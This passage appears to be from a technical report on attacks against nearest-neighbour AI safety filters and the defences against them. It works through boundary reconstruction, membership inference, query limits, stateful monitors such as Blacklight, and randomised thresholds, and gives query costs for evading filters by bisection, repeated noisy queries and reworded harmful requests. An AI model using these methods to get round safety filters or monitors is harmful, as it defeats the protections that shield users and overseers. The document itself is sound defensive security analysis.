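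The four-point bank allows only inputs with x < 2 and y < 2. A bank with a safe example at (1,1) and unsafe examples at (3,1) and (1,3) shares no examples with it but gives the same labels, because the bisectors are again x = 2 and y = 2. The safe example could be at any point (a, b) in the allowed region, as long as the unsafe examples are at its mirror images, (4 − a, b) and (a, 4 − b). An attacker therefore can't identify the stored examples from labels alone, however many queries they send.

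The same is true of the idealised filter with 100 examples in 384 dimensions and a single neighbour. The differences among its examples span 99 directions, which leaves 285 directions perpendicular to all of them. If every example moves by the same amount in one of those directions, any query's squared distances to the examples all change equally, so their order and the query's label stay the same.

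### One known example can unlock the others

An attacker who knows the boundary and one stored example can find other stored examples by reflecting the known one in the boundary. In the four-point bank, reflecting (0,0) in the line x = 2 gives (4,0), and reflecting it in y = 2 gives (0,4). In the 384-dimensional filter, each safe cell borders all 50 unsafe cells, so reflecting one known safe example in its 50 pieces of boundary locates every unsafe example. Reflecting one of those unsafe examples in its own pieces then locates the other 49 safe examples. The attacker would first have to work out which pieces border the known example's cell. Nobody appears to have tried this on a real filter, and it requires exact boundaries, which text queries can't normally provide.

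A list of candidates can also resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a public dataset contains safe texts at (0,0) and (1,1) and unsafe texts at (4,0), (0,4) and (3,1), but nothing at (1,3). Of the banks an operator could build from these texts, only the one consisting of (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4) has edges at x = 2 and y = 2.

### Membership inference on trained safety classifiers

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a text and tries to determine whether it was among the data used to build a classifier. For a classifier that detects users in distress, a positive result could reveal that a particular person's conversation was in the data.

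In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on trained classifiers. They fine-tuned three Llama models and one Gemma model, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to label text as safe or unsafe. The data included single prompts, longer jailbreak attempts, and emotional-support and therapy conversations. Each classifier had 800 to 5,000 training examples. Some runs updated all the weights, while others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

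The attacker sees the probability the target classifier assigns to each label, which is more than label-only access provides. The attacker also has a reference classifier trained on similar but separate data. For each candidate example, the attack takes the logarithm of the target's probability for the correct label and subtracts the logarithm of the reference's. A large difference suggests that the example was in the target's training data.

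An easy example reveals little about whether the target model has memorised it. If the target assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the reference model assigns it 0.98, their natural log probabilities differ by about 0.01. For an ambiguous example, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.40, a log difference of 0.81. An ambiguous example is hard to classify confidently from general patterns, so the target's confidence probably comes from having memorised it.

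Hughes and colleagues therefore used a third classifier, trained on other data, to choose the candidates, keeping those for which it gave the correct label the lowest probability. They call these boundary examples, but the rule can also select texts that the third classifier confidently mislabels, which may lie far from the boundary on the wrong side.

Across the safety datasets, this selection raised the attack's AUROC under LoRA by 0.12 to 0.16 for safe examples and by 0.04 to 0.08 for unsafe ones. When training updated all the weights, the gains were 0.02 to 0.13 for safe examples and 0.08 to 0.18 for unsafe ones. Categories that depend on subjective judgement, such as controversial topics and hate speech, tended to leak more than drug abuse or financial crime.

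The paper gives a clearer before-and-after comparison for a related task, screening Reddit posts for signs of depression. The table shows the attack's AUROC and the share of training examples it identified while wrongly labelling 5% of other examples as training data.

| Classifier | AUROC, all posts | AUROC, boundary posts | Identified, all posts | Identified, boundary posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
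| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.606 | 0.867 | 14.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.652 | 0.867 | 16.5% | 37.5% |

The boundary figures are less certain than they look because the selection kept only 20 examples per label. It is also unclear which attack produced the headline result. According to the abstract, the boundary attack recovered 19% of conversations flagged for distress at a 5% false positive rate, but the detailed results list the matching figure, 18.9%, under the attack without boundary selection.

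### What this implies for a stored bank

The attack works on a trained classifier only to the extent that the classifier has memorised its examples in its weights. A nearest-neighbour filter stores the examples themselves and compares every input with them, so their exposure doesn't depend on memorisation. The measured success rates therefore don't apply to stored banks, but ambiguous examples are probably still more exposed than others.

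Under kNNGuard's 1/distance weighting, a text that matches a stored unsafe example should score close to 1 even if all its other neighbours are safe. Without the stored copy, the same text would score 0. A text surrounded by unsafe examples scores close to 1 either way, so its score reveals almost nothing about whether it is stored.

A stored copy has less influence on SALLIE's unweighted vote. It is the nearest neighbour at each of the 16 layers, so it supplies 16 of the 80 votes. Those votes could still raise a text's malicious count from 40 to 56, past the threshold of about 52.

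Labels alone can also provide evidence that a text is stored. Suppose that one in 20 of an attacker's unsafe candidates is in the bank, and that the filter always blocks a stored unsafe text. If the filter also blocks 99% of similar texts that aren't stored, a block leaves the probability that the candidate is stored at about 5%. If it blocks only 10% of them, a block raises the probability to about 34%. The attacker needs a way to estimate this rate, such as a substitute filter built from other public examples.

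### What neighbour lists disclose

An operator might return the identities of the nearest examples without their text, locations or distances, but such lists can still reveal a good deal. In 2019, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed how to attack an encrypted database that discloses only which k records it returns for each query. Their attacks worked on one-dimensional data, where the records in each list are neighbours in sorted order. If the lists are {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}, the order must be A, B, C, D or the reverse.

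Researchers disagree about how far this extends to long vectors. According to *Privacy-Preserving Approximate k-Nearest-Neighbors Search* (2021), Kornaropoulos and colleagues argued that their attack also applies in many dimensions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, counter that high-dimensional search has no global order to recover, which makes the existing techniques hard to apply directly. A small bank gives another reason for doubt, because even a complete ranked list for every possible query wouldn't determine where the 100 examples are. Moving them all together in a direction perpendicular to the differences between them never changes the order of the neighbours.

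A record's category is easier to recover than its location. Zhang and colleagues consider an observer who sees only the record identifiers that an encrypted search returns. The observer measures the link between two records by dividing the number of queries that returned both by the number that returned at least one. The observer then groups strongly linked records and uses a few known labels to identify each group's category. With 1% of the labels known, the attack labelled 84.3% of records correctly on the best of four datasets and 27.8% on the worst.

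Someone probing a safety filter would know more from the start than this observer, because they choose the queries and see the decisions. If the filter identified only the single nearest example alongside each decision, the decision would directly reveal that example's label.

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting K-Nearest Neighbor Queries from Location Inference Attacks*, show how ranked lists can reveal locations in two dimensions. They studied services that list nearby users in order of distance but hide the distances. One of their attacks has these steps:

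1. The attacker queries from a point where the target is last on the list of k users.
2. An accomplice moves closer or further away, guided by bisection, until they take the target's place at rank k. The accomplice and the target are then about equally far away, which puts the target on a circle of known radius.
3. The attacker repeats this from a second point. The two circles meet at two places, and a query at each shows which is closer to the target.

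In simulations on two real and two artificial datasets, this attack and a faster variant located the target within 100 metres in at least about 89% of trials. On one real dataset with lists of ten users, the circle attack succeeded 97.2% of the time, with an average error of 27 metres.

The attack depends on the accomplice, whose location the attacker knows and can change. A safety filter has no exact equivalent unless outsiders can influence which examples it stores. An operator who automatically stored texts reported by users could give attackers that influence.

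### What differential privacy guarantees

Hughes and colleagues tried to weaken membership inference by adding random noise to the classifier's outputs. Moderate noise lowered the attack's AUROC by two to five percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. The defence worked reasonably well against this attack, but another might do better. For example, if the noise were fresh each time, an attacker could repeat a query and average the answers.

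Differential privacy instead sets a limit that applies to every attack. Let S be a bank, and let S′ be the same bank with one example added or removed. Let A(S) be everything the filter releases when it uses S. The filter is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of banks and every set E of possible outcomes:

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ

At ε = 1, one example can make an outcome at most 2.72 times as likely, plus a small allowance δ, often set at 0.00001. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

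The definition of differential privacy directly limits membership inference. If an attacker has a 5% chance of concluding that an example is in the bank when it is absent, their chance of concluding this when it is present is at most 13.6% at ε = 1 and 36.9% at ε = 2.

An ordinary nearest-neighbour filter is not differentially private, because it always gives the same answer to the same input. Removing a relevant example changes the answer to some input, so the probability of the original answer drops from 1 to 0. This satisfies the definition only if δ is 1, which makes the guarantee meaningless. A private filter therefore has to add randomness.

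### Charging each stored example for its influence

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Private Prediction Strikes Back!*, developed Individual Kernelized Nearest Neighbor, or Ind-KNN, which adds this randomness to a nearest-neighbour vote. It gives each stored example its own privacy budget, B. For each query, it then does the following:

1. It selects every active example whose similarity to the query is at least a fixed minimum.
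2. It counts the selected examples and adds random noise with variance σ₁² to the count. Each selected example pays 1/(2σ₁²) from its budget.
3. Each selected example votes for its own label, with a weight w that depends on its similarity to the query. The method reduces w if the example can't afford the full vote.
4. It adds noise with variance σ₂²K to each label's total, where K is the noisy count, and returns the label with the highest total. Each voter pays w²/(2σ₂²K).
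5. It retires any example whose remaining budget is too small to pay for another count.

Examples that aren't selected incur no privacy loss. This is why the method uses a minimum similarity instead of choosing the k nearest examples. In a k-nearest vote, removing one neighbour brings in the next nearest example, so each example can affect whether others take part.

kNNGuard would need changes for the same reason. It chooses the 13 nearest examples, and its bank's mean and standard deviation influence every hidden-state vector, so every example affects every answer. An operator could compute those statistics from public texts instead.

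The charge to each example is lower when more examples share the vote. Suppose B is 0.03, σ₂ is 1 and every vote has full weight. Ignoring the charge for the count, an example can take part in 12 answers if each vote involves 200 examples, and in 120 if each involves 2,000. Zhu and colleagues explain that an answer in a dense region depends on many examples and so reveals little about any one of them.

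A bank of 100 examples is too small to benefit much from this. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, B is about 0.03. For a full-weight example to take part in 100 answers, the noise in each label's total would need a standard deviation of about 40 votes. kNNGuard has only 50 examples of each label, so the noise would often determine the answer. SALLIE's bank of about 65,000 would suit the method better. These figures follow from Ind-KNN's formulas, and other private methods might do somewhat better.

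Zhu and colleagues tested Ind-KNN on two image datasets and two text datasets, none of them about safety. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, accuracy over 1,000 queries was 96.9% without privacy, 96.4% at ε = 2 and 95.2% at ε = 0.5. With a weaker image encoder, accuracy fell more, from 84.7% without privacy to 79.4% at ε = 0.5.

The guarantee covers the whole sequence of answers, even if an attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. Further queries don't weaken it, but they can make the filter less accurate as examples use up their privacy budgets and are retired. In a safety filter, an attacker could repeatedly ask about one harmful topic until the unsafe examples that block it had been retired. The tests used ordinary queries, so they don't show how quickly this would happen. An operator could block everything once too few examples remained, but then the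 attacker could make the filter reject legitimate questions on that topic.

### Adding noise to the bank itself

Sun and colleagues instead add noise to the stored locations before the service answers any queries. Every later answer uses the altered data, so queries don't use up a privacy budget and no example has to be retired. With this noise, the success rate of their faster attack fell below 3%.

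The method made neighbour lists much less accurate. On one real dataset at ε = 1, only 46% of the true ten nearest users remained on the list. This might matter less for a safety filter, since replacing one unsafe neighbour with another doesn't change the vote. But the method worked on two-dimensional data, and protecting a vector of 384 numbers would generally take far more noise.

### Why the boundary can remain visible

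Differential privacy limits what a classifier's answers reveal about any one stored example, but the decision boundary usually reflects what many examples have in common. If thousands of stored texts concern the same harmful request, removing one barely changes the answers. A differentially private classifier can therefore keep blocking that request, and users can learn that it does.

The protection also weakens for groups of examples. At ε = 1, applying the definition once for each of ten examples raises the factor from 2.72 to about 22,000. An operator who stored ten messages from one person would have to treat them as a single unit to give that person the full guarantee.

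Because Ind-KNN's answers are public, one version of it adds past queries and their released labels to the bank as new examples, with no limit on how often they can vote. On CIFAR-10, this let it answer 3,000 queries instead of 2,000 without losing accuracy. An attacker can train a copy of the classifier on the same queries and labels. The copy would reveal no more about any one stored example than the answers did, but it could still help the attacker find inputs that the filter allows.

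Suppose an operator replaces each point in the four-point bank with 1,000 examples packed closely around it. Removing any one example would barely move the edges at x = 2 and y = 2. With about 2,000 examples sharing each vote, the budgets in the earlier calculation would last roughly 120 answers, while drawing both edges took only 47 queries. Noise would blur the last few steps of each search, where the queries are close to the edge, but the attacker could still learn roughly where both edges are before the examples were retired.

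## Do query limits and monitoring prevent reconstruction?

An operator can also try to stop an attacker from getting enough answers to reconstruct the decision boundary. A query limit caps the number of answers, while stateful monitoring examines the history of queries for signs of a search. The evidence on monitoring comes mostly from neural-network image classifiers, so we have to infer how well it would work for a nearest-neighbour safety classifier.

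### What a limit achieves

The operator can limit each account's total queries, its queries per period (such as a day), or the number of blocked answers it may receive before suspension. The table shows how long four tasks would take at 100 queries per account per day.

| Attacker's task | Queries | One account | 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the two edges of the four-point boundary | 47 | 1 day | 1 day |
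| Reconstruct one flat piece in 384 dimensions | 3,840 | 39 days | 1 day |
| Get the labels of 10,000 chosen texts | 10,000 | 100 days | 1 day |
| Reconstruct all 2,500 pieces of an idealised filter | 2.8 million | 77 years | 2 days |

For an attacker with one account, the limit prevents a full reconstruction but only delays a partial one. It also does little to stop the attacker from improving a partial copy, because each halving of the error takes only one more bisection query per boundary point. For the flat piece in 384 dimensions, that means 384 more queries, or four more days.

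A limit works better when the number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, because halving the error ε then doubles that number. Gaikwad's worst-case rate for random abstention grows this way, and the formula gives the same growth for a filter that never abstains. An attacker who can submit only text, and so can't bisect freely, may be closer to this case.

Commercial query limits can be far too high to protect a boundary. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's image-classification service at the time allowed 1,800 queries per minute per user, at $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that rate and price, the 3,840 queries would take about two minutes and cost $6, and the 2.8 million would take 26 hours and cost $4,200.

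A limit on blocked answers can force an attacker to use many more queries than bisection needs. Suppose an attacker divides a segment into 1,024 equal parts and wants to know which one contains the boundary. Bisection normally takes ten queries. If the operator suspends the account at the first blocked answer, the attacker has to advance from the allowed end one part at a time, which can take 1,023 queries.

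This protection weakens quickly as the operator tolerates more blocked answers. If at most b of q answers are blocked, there are C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,b) possible sequences of answers, where C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose i answers from q. The attacker needs at least 1,024 possible sequences to tell the parts apart.

| Blocked answers before suspension | Queries needed in the worst case |
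|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 11 |
| No limit | 10 |

A limit strict enough to hinder reconstruction would also suspend many honest users. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless prompts, roughly SALLIE's rate, someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts gets five wrongful blocks on average. If the errors are independent, that person has about a 56% chance of getting at least five.

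### Many accounts

Per-account query limits work only if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with the company's language model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account.

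According to Anthropic, the laboratories were training their own models on Claude's responses. Copying a language model is different from reconstructing a safety filter, and a written response carries far more information than "allowed" or "blocked", so the figures don't show how much of a filter's boundary 16 million queries would reveal. They do suggest that a well-funded attacker can spread a very large number of queries across many accounts. At 670 queries per account, an attacker would need six accounts to reconstruct one flat piece in 384 dimensions and about 4,200 to reconstruct the whole idealised boundary.

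Banning accounts did not end the campaigns, because the services that resold access to Claude replaced the banned accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with unrelated customers' requests.

An operator who can link the accounts can apply one limit to the whole group. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata, and detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. It has also tightened verification for the account types that attackers exploited most often, such as education and security research accounts. These checks make each new account harder to obtain, which hinders an attack that needs thousands of accounts more than one that needs six.

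### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Stateful monitoring looks for a pattern in the queries themselves. Chen and colleagues designed their monitor to catch attackers who repeatedly alter an image until a classifier mislabels it. It works in five steps:

1. An encoder turns each image into a vector of 256 numbers. Its training places altered versions of the same image close together.
2. The monitor stores the vectors of each user's recent queries.
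3. For each new query, it finds the 50 nearest stored vectors and computes their average distance.
4. If this average is below a threshold, the monitor flags the query as part of an attack.
5. The operator bans the account, either at once or after a delay, and the monitor clears that user's history.

Chen and colleagues set the detection threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger an alarm if submitted in random order. They ran two attacks that use only the model's output labels. The Boundary Attack used an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, while NES used 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, so the only obstacle the defence creates is the number of accounts the attacker would have to replace.

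In both cases, the monitor made about one detection every 51 queries. It can't flag anything until it has 50 earlier queries to compare, and it starts over after each ban, so against these attacks it worked much like a limit of 51 queries per account. The 47 queries that reveal both edges of the four-point boundary would fit within that limit.

### Monitoring all accounts together

Blacklight compares each query with those from every account. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, made this affordable by storing a short fingerprint of each image:

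1. The system rounds the pixel values to a few coarse levels, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. It moves a window of 20 or 50 values along the image and applies a one-way hash to each position. A hash is a number computed from the data that is very hard to reverse. A secret value added to the calculation makes it unpredictable to outsiders.
3. It keeps 50 of the hashes, chosen by a fixed rule, as the fingerprint.
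4. If more than 25 of them match a stored fingerprint, the system flags the query and refuses to answer it.

Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with Chen and colleagues' monitor on small colour images. The table gives results for three label-only attacks that continued after each detection.

| Attack | Attack queries detected, Chen and colleagues' monitor | Attack queries detected, Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded, Chen and colleagues' monitor | Attacks that succeeded, Blacklight |
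|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

HopSkipJump most closely resembles the attacks on a nearest-neighbour boundary, because each of its rounds begins with a bisection. Blacklight detected it after an average of six queries. At the default setting, fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images triggered a false alarm.

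Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) tested the final version of Blacklight on eight attacks. It detected most of them within two to nine queries, and none succeeded. The team also applied the method to text classification. Attackers who adapt to the monitor have since defeated many published designs. Ali, Azad and colleagues found in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that these include newer designs whose developers had claimed complete robustness.

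### What a similarity test can and cannot stop

A monitor of this kind is itself a similarity test with a threshold. Chen and colleagues' version resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier whose stored examples are past queries, but it measures how near they are to the new query instead of taking a vote on their labels.

The monitor has its own decision boundary, which its bans can gradually reveal. Chen and colleagues estimate that each banned account could reveal about 5.6 bits of information about their secret encoder, and expect that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn enough. They suggest delaying bans to reduce the leak. One version bans accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, which limits the leak to about 4.4 bits per banned account.

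Such a test easily detects bisection because the queries get closer together. In the four-point example, suppose a monitor rejects any query within 0.1 of an earlier one. The first search along the x-axis gets answers at 2.5, 1.25, 1.875, 2.1875 and 2.031. The sixth query, at 1.953, is only 0.078 from an earlier one, so the monitor rejects it. The attacker knows the boundary lies between 1.875 and 2.031, a range of 0.16 instead of the 0.005 that ten answers would have given.

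In general, such a monitor stops a bisection when the remaining interval is between one and two times the monitor's threshold. If it compares queries across all accounts, opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. The attacker can still draw a rough map of the boundary, because separate searches don't have to come close to each other.

An attacker may need only a rough map of the decision boundary to evade the classifier. When the attacker with a blocked input at (3,1) bisects towards the allowed point (0,0), the monitor answers four queries and rejects the fifth. By then the attacker has an allowed input about 1.19 units from the original, compared with 1.05 after ten unmonitored queries. A larger monitoring threshold would force the attacker to change the input more, but it would also reject more queries from honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled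 Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, treat this conflict as fundamental and derive upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of monitors.

Some attacks leave no cluster to detect. Chen and colleagues note that their monitor protects only against attempts to alter a particular image. An attacker who would accept any mislabelled image could submit different ones, and would need about 13 attempts against their 92%-accurate classifier. Similarly, an attacker could try unrelated jailbreaks against a safety filter, and SALLIE missed 39% of the jailbreaks in its test set.

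An attacker can also extract a filter without close queries by submitting varied texts from a public collection, which may produce a history that looks like ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues left detecting extraction to future work, but they mention PRADA, an earlier monitor built to detect it. PRADA checks whether the distances between a user's queries follow the distribution expected of honest use. Li and colleagues found that PRADA needed 111 to 115 queries to detect the evasion attacks they tried.

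*PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also tests monitoring against attacks on training data. It scores each query by its average distance from the most similar past queries in a sliding window. The monitor detected the attacks after two queries. Its AUROC was close to 1 for membership inference attacks that search for the decision boundary, but only 0.69 to 0.92 for attempts to reconstruct training images.

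### False alarms in newer tests

Blacklight's low false-alarm rate was measured on collections of unrelated images. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested it on attack queries mixed with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 stills from video cameras, many of which looked alike. They also tested Blacklight with settings tuned for accuracy, and their own two-phase monitor.

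| Monitor | Attacks detected, small images | False alarms, small images | Attacks detected, large images | False alarms, large images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The paper defines the false-alarm rate both as the share of harmless queries that the monitor flags and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. The first definition fits these figures better. If Blacklight flagged every camera still and no other harmless image, its rate would be 2,000 out of 7,000, or 29%. Lee and colleagues confirm that the stills caused most of the false alarms. The rate therefore depends heavily on how many look-alike queries honest users send, and both 0.1% and 31% can be correct for the same monitor.

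The two-phase monitor groups similar queries, then checks the classifier's scores for each group in order of arrival. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend, which scores for unrelated camera stills usually don't. The operator can run this check even if users see only labels.

However, the second phase needs at least 15 similar queries, and the monitor took an average of 20 queries to detect attacks on small images and 45 on large ones. A single ten-query bisection would finish before the monitor could raise an alarm.

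When attacks are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of a service's million daily queries are part of attacks, and a monitor catches 97% of them while flagging 0.1% of the rest. It raises 97 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If each alarm flags a different user, about 91% of the flagged users are innocent.

### The cost to honest users

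The harm a false alarm does to an innocent user depends on how the operator responds. Li and colleagues chose to reject individual queries rather than ban accounts, because a ban punishes an innocent user more severely and a determined attacker can open another account. AdvQDet, one of the monitors that Ali and colleagues evaluated, instead repeats its answer to the most similar earlier query. In a safety filter, a prober would learn nothing new from a cluster of similar queries, but a user who had removed the objectionable part of a request might still get the old "blocked" answer. Ali and colleagues note that AdvQDet's developers did not report its false-alarm rate.

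Text filters have particular difficulty with people who rephrase. If a filter blocks a harmless question about medicine doses, the user will probably reword it and try again. A good encoder places the versions close together, which helps the filter recognise paraphrases of harmful requests but also makes this user's attempts look like a search for the decision boundary. Checking for a trend in the scores may not distinguish the two, because this user is also responding to earlier answers. Lee and colleagues' harmless sequences did not test this, because they were camera stills and noisy copies of an image, which are not chosen in response to the classifier.

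Shared accounts cause a similar problem. A company may send all its customers' prompts through one account, often with the same instructions added to each, which makes the prompts resemble each other even if the customers' questions don't. One customer's probing could use up everyone's query limit or get the whole account banned. A separate identifier for each customer would help, if the company assigns them reliably.

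Monitoring also requires the operator to keep a record of users' queries. The storage is manageable. Chen and colleagues calculated that 100 hours of continuous use at Google's rate limit would produce 10.8 million vectors per user, or 5.5 gigabytes. Searching the record can be a bigger problem. Li and colleagues found that with a million stored images from all accounts, Chen and colleagues' method added 240 times the classifier's normal running time to each query, which is why Blacklight uses hashes.

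Deleting the history sooner protects privacy but lets a patient attacker finish sooner. In Li and colleagues' 2020 tests, an attacker who waited for Blacklight's history to be cleared after every rejection needed at least 1,092 resets on average, or about three years if the operator cleared it daily. But those attacks take hundreds or thousands of queries, and a bisection needs far fewer.

Chen and colleagues store vectors instead of images partly to reduce the privacy risk, but a vector may still reveal much of a text's content. Hashes are safer to keep and work well for detecting copied passages, but a paraphrase may share few exact word sequences with the original. A monitor meant to catch reworded prompts would therefore probably have to store vectors of users' messages.

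## Do randomised thresholds hide the boundary?

A randomised threshold makes some of the filter's answers unreliable, whereas query limits and monitoring restrict how many answers an attacker gets but leave each one accurate. The filter adds random noise to its threshold before each decision, so it may block an input near the threshold on one attempt and allow it on the next. This disrupts bisection, because one wrong answer makes the attacker discard the half of the segment that contains the boundary.

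### Averaging out fresh noise

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and the filter draws a new value for every query. The chance that it blocks an input is then

Φ((score − threshold)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The filter blocks an input exactly at the threshold half the time, and any input above it more than half the time. An attacker can therefore submit the same input repeatedly and go by the more common answer.

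Let Δ be the distance between the input's score and the threshold without noise. If Δ is small compared with σ, the number of repeats, n, follows in three steps:

1. The chance of blocking differs from one half by about Δ/(σ√(2π)), because 1/(σ√(2π)) is the height of the bell curve at its centre.
2. The observed share of blocks has a standard error of about 1/(2√n), as in n tosses of a fair coin.
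3. Setting the difference equal to two standard errors gives n ≈ 4(π/2)(σ/Δ)².

With σ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.01, this is about 157 repeats, after which the more common answer is correct about 98% of the time. The table covers other distances for the same σ.

| Distance from threshold | Chance that noise reverses the decision | Chance that two identical queries get different answers | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
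| 0.05 | 16% | 27% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 34% | 45% | 39 |
| 0.01 | 42% | 49% | 157 |
| 0.001 | 49% | 50% | 15,700 |

Halving the error in a boundary point's estimated location takes one more query without noise, but requires about four times as many queries in total with noise. A query limit therefore protects a noisy boundary better than an exact one, particularly against an attacker who needs high precision.

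The noise that protects the boundary also changes decisions on honest requests. If a harmless request scores 0.01 below the threshold, the filter blocks it 42% of the time, and resending it has about an even chance of changing the result. The total number of reversed decisions depends on how many requests score near the threshold. If 0.2% of honest requests fall in each band of scores 0.01 wide, noise with σ = 0.05 reverses about 0.8% of all decisions on honest requests.

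Doubling σ doubles that penalty but quadruples the repeats needed, from 157 to 628. This favours the operator, but 628 queries are still very few and would take only 21 seconds at the rate Google's image-classification service once allowed.

### What the noise gives away

Fresh noise can also help an attacker who isn't trying to find the boundary. A fixed threshold always blocks a harmful input that scores 0.1 too high, but with noise of σ = 0.05, the filter allows it 2.3% of the time. An attacker who submits it 100 times therefore has a 90% chance of getting it through at least once. Random abstention has a similar weakness, but fresh noise can let through inputs that the fixed threshold would always block.

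The noise also reveals scores that the operator chose to withhold. How often the filter blocks an input depends on how far its score is from the threshold, so an attacker can estimate the score by repeating the query. If the filter blocks an input 73% of the time and σ is 0.05, the score is about 0.03 above the threshold. After 157 repeats near the threshold, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.005. Even without knowing σ, the attacker can tell which of two inputs scores lower, and so which way to move.

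How much the noise hides depends on the kind of vote. With a single neighbour, every score is 0 or 1, so noise of 0.05 around a threshold of 0.5 almost never changes a decision. The 47 queries still reveal the four-point boundary as well as before. Blurring that boundary would require adding noise to the distances instead.

With an unweighted vote among 13 neighbours, the scores closest to 0.5 are 6/13 and 7/13, both about 0.038 away, so around ten repeats are enough to tell which side of the threshold any input is on. The filter blocks inputs scoring 6/13 22% of the time and inputs scoring 7/13 78% of the time, so the attacker also learns the number of unsafe neighbours from the block rate. A SALLIE score moves in steps of 1/80, and an input one vote from the threshold would need about 100 repeats at this noise level. A distance-weighted score can be arbitrarily close to the threshold, so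 the number of repeats needed has no upper limit.

### Attacks designed for noisy answers

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that repetition can adapt any extraction attack to random errors, provided the chance of a wrong answer never exceeds some fixed value ρ below one half. If the original attack takes q queries and fails with probability at most δ, the adapted attack fails with probability at most 2δ and takes

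8q × ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)²

queries. For q = 900, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.4, that is about 2 million. An attack built for noisy answers needed far fewer in their experiments. It extracted a flat boundary in 64 dimensions with 36,546 queries, at a cost of $3.65, when the classifier reversed 40% of its answers at random. A different attack had taken 900 queries to reach the same precision without noise.

With noise on the threshold, the chance of a wrong answer approaches one half as an input approaches the boundary, so no value of ρ below one half bounds this chance for every input. The attacker can still get closer to the boundary, but each step takes more queries than the last.

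*PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the HopSkipJump attack to noisy answers by estimating how the probability of each answer changes near the boundary. It tested published randomised defences, none of which were nearest-neighbour filters, and found them almost no more robust than the same classifiers without randomness.

### Noise fixed by the input

An operator can prevent averaging over identical queries by making the noise depend on the input. For example, the filter can set the noise from a hash of the text and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same threshold. Honest users then no longer see a decision change when they resend a request, although some decisions are still wrong.

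An attacker can get around noise that is fixed for each input by submitting many inputs that are nearly the same. Take the two-point bank from earlier, where a distance-weighted vote and a threshold of 0.5 put the boundary at x = 2. All points with x = 2.04 and y between −0.1 and 0.1 have scores of about 0.51, but each has its own noise. The filter blocks about 58% of them, so querying 157 different points reveals which side of the boundary they are on as reliably as querying one point 157 times would if the noise were redrawn for each query.

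With text, the variants' scores will differ more. If their standard deviation is τ, the formula becomes n ≈ 2π(σ² + τ²)/Δ², where Δ is now the average score's distance from the threshold. With τ = 0.02, the attacker needs 182 variants instead of 157. The result applies to the group, so an attacker interested in one particular wording has to choose variants with very similar scores.

kNNGuard's sentence encoder cuts off long texts, so edits past the cutoff don't change that branch's score. The hidden-state branch does process the ending, so the combined score may still change. If the noise depends on the full text, each such edit also produces a new threshold.

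The operator could instead use the same noise for all inputs in a small region of vector space, so that an attacker could no longer average it out by querying nearby variants. But the filter would then have a fixed threshold within each region, slightly higher or lower than the original. Bisection would find this shifted boundary with the usual number of queries, and this is the boundary the attacker has to cross.

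Fixed noise also means that a wording that gets past the filter once will get past it every time, for anyone who uses it. If a harmful request scores 0.01 above the threshold, each rewording with a similar score has about a 42% chance of getting through, and three rewordings give an 81% chance that at least one does.

### ADS-C and repeated queries

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, argue that repeating a query can undo any defence that draws new randomness each time. Their defence is therefore a fixed function of the input. It protects classifiers that return a probability for every class, since an attacker could train a copy on those probabilities. A small hidden model estimates which changes to the probabilities would most harm a copy. The defence then makes those changes as large as it can within a chosen limit, without altering the most probable class.

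On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy from 47.3% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the copy's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 51.8%. The protected classifier lost no accuracy in either case. But the defence never changes a label, so copies trained only on the returned labels reached 47.0% on CIFAR-100 and 81.6% on CIFAR-10.

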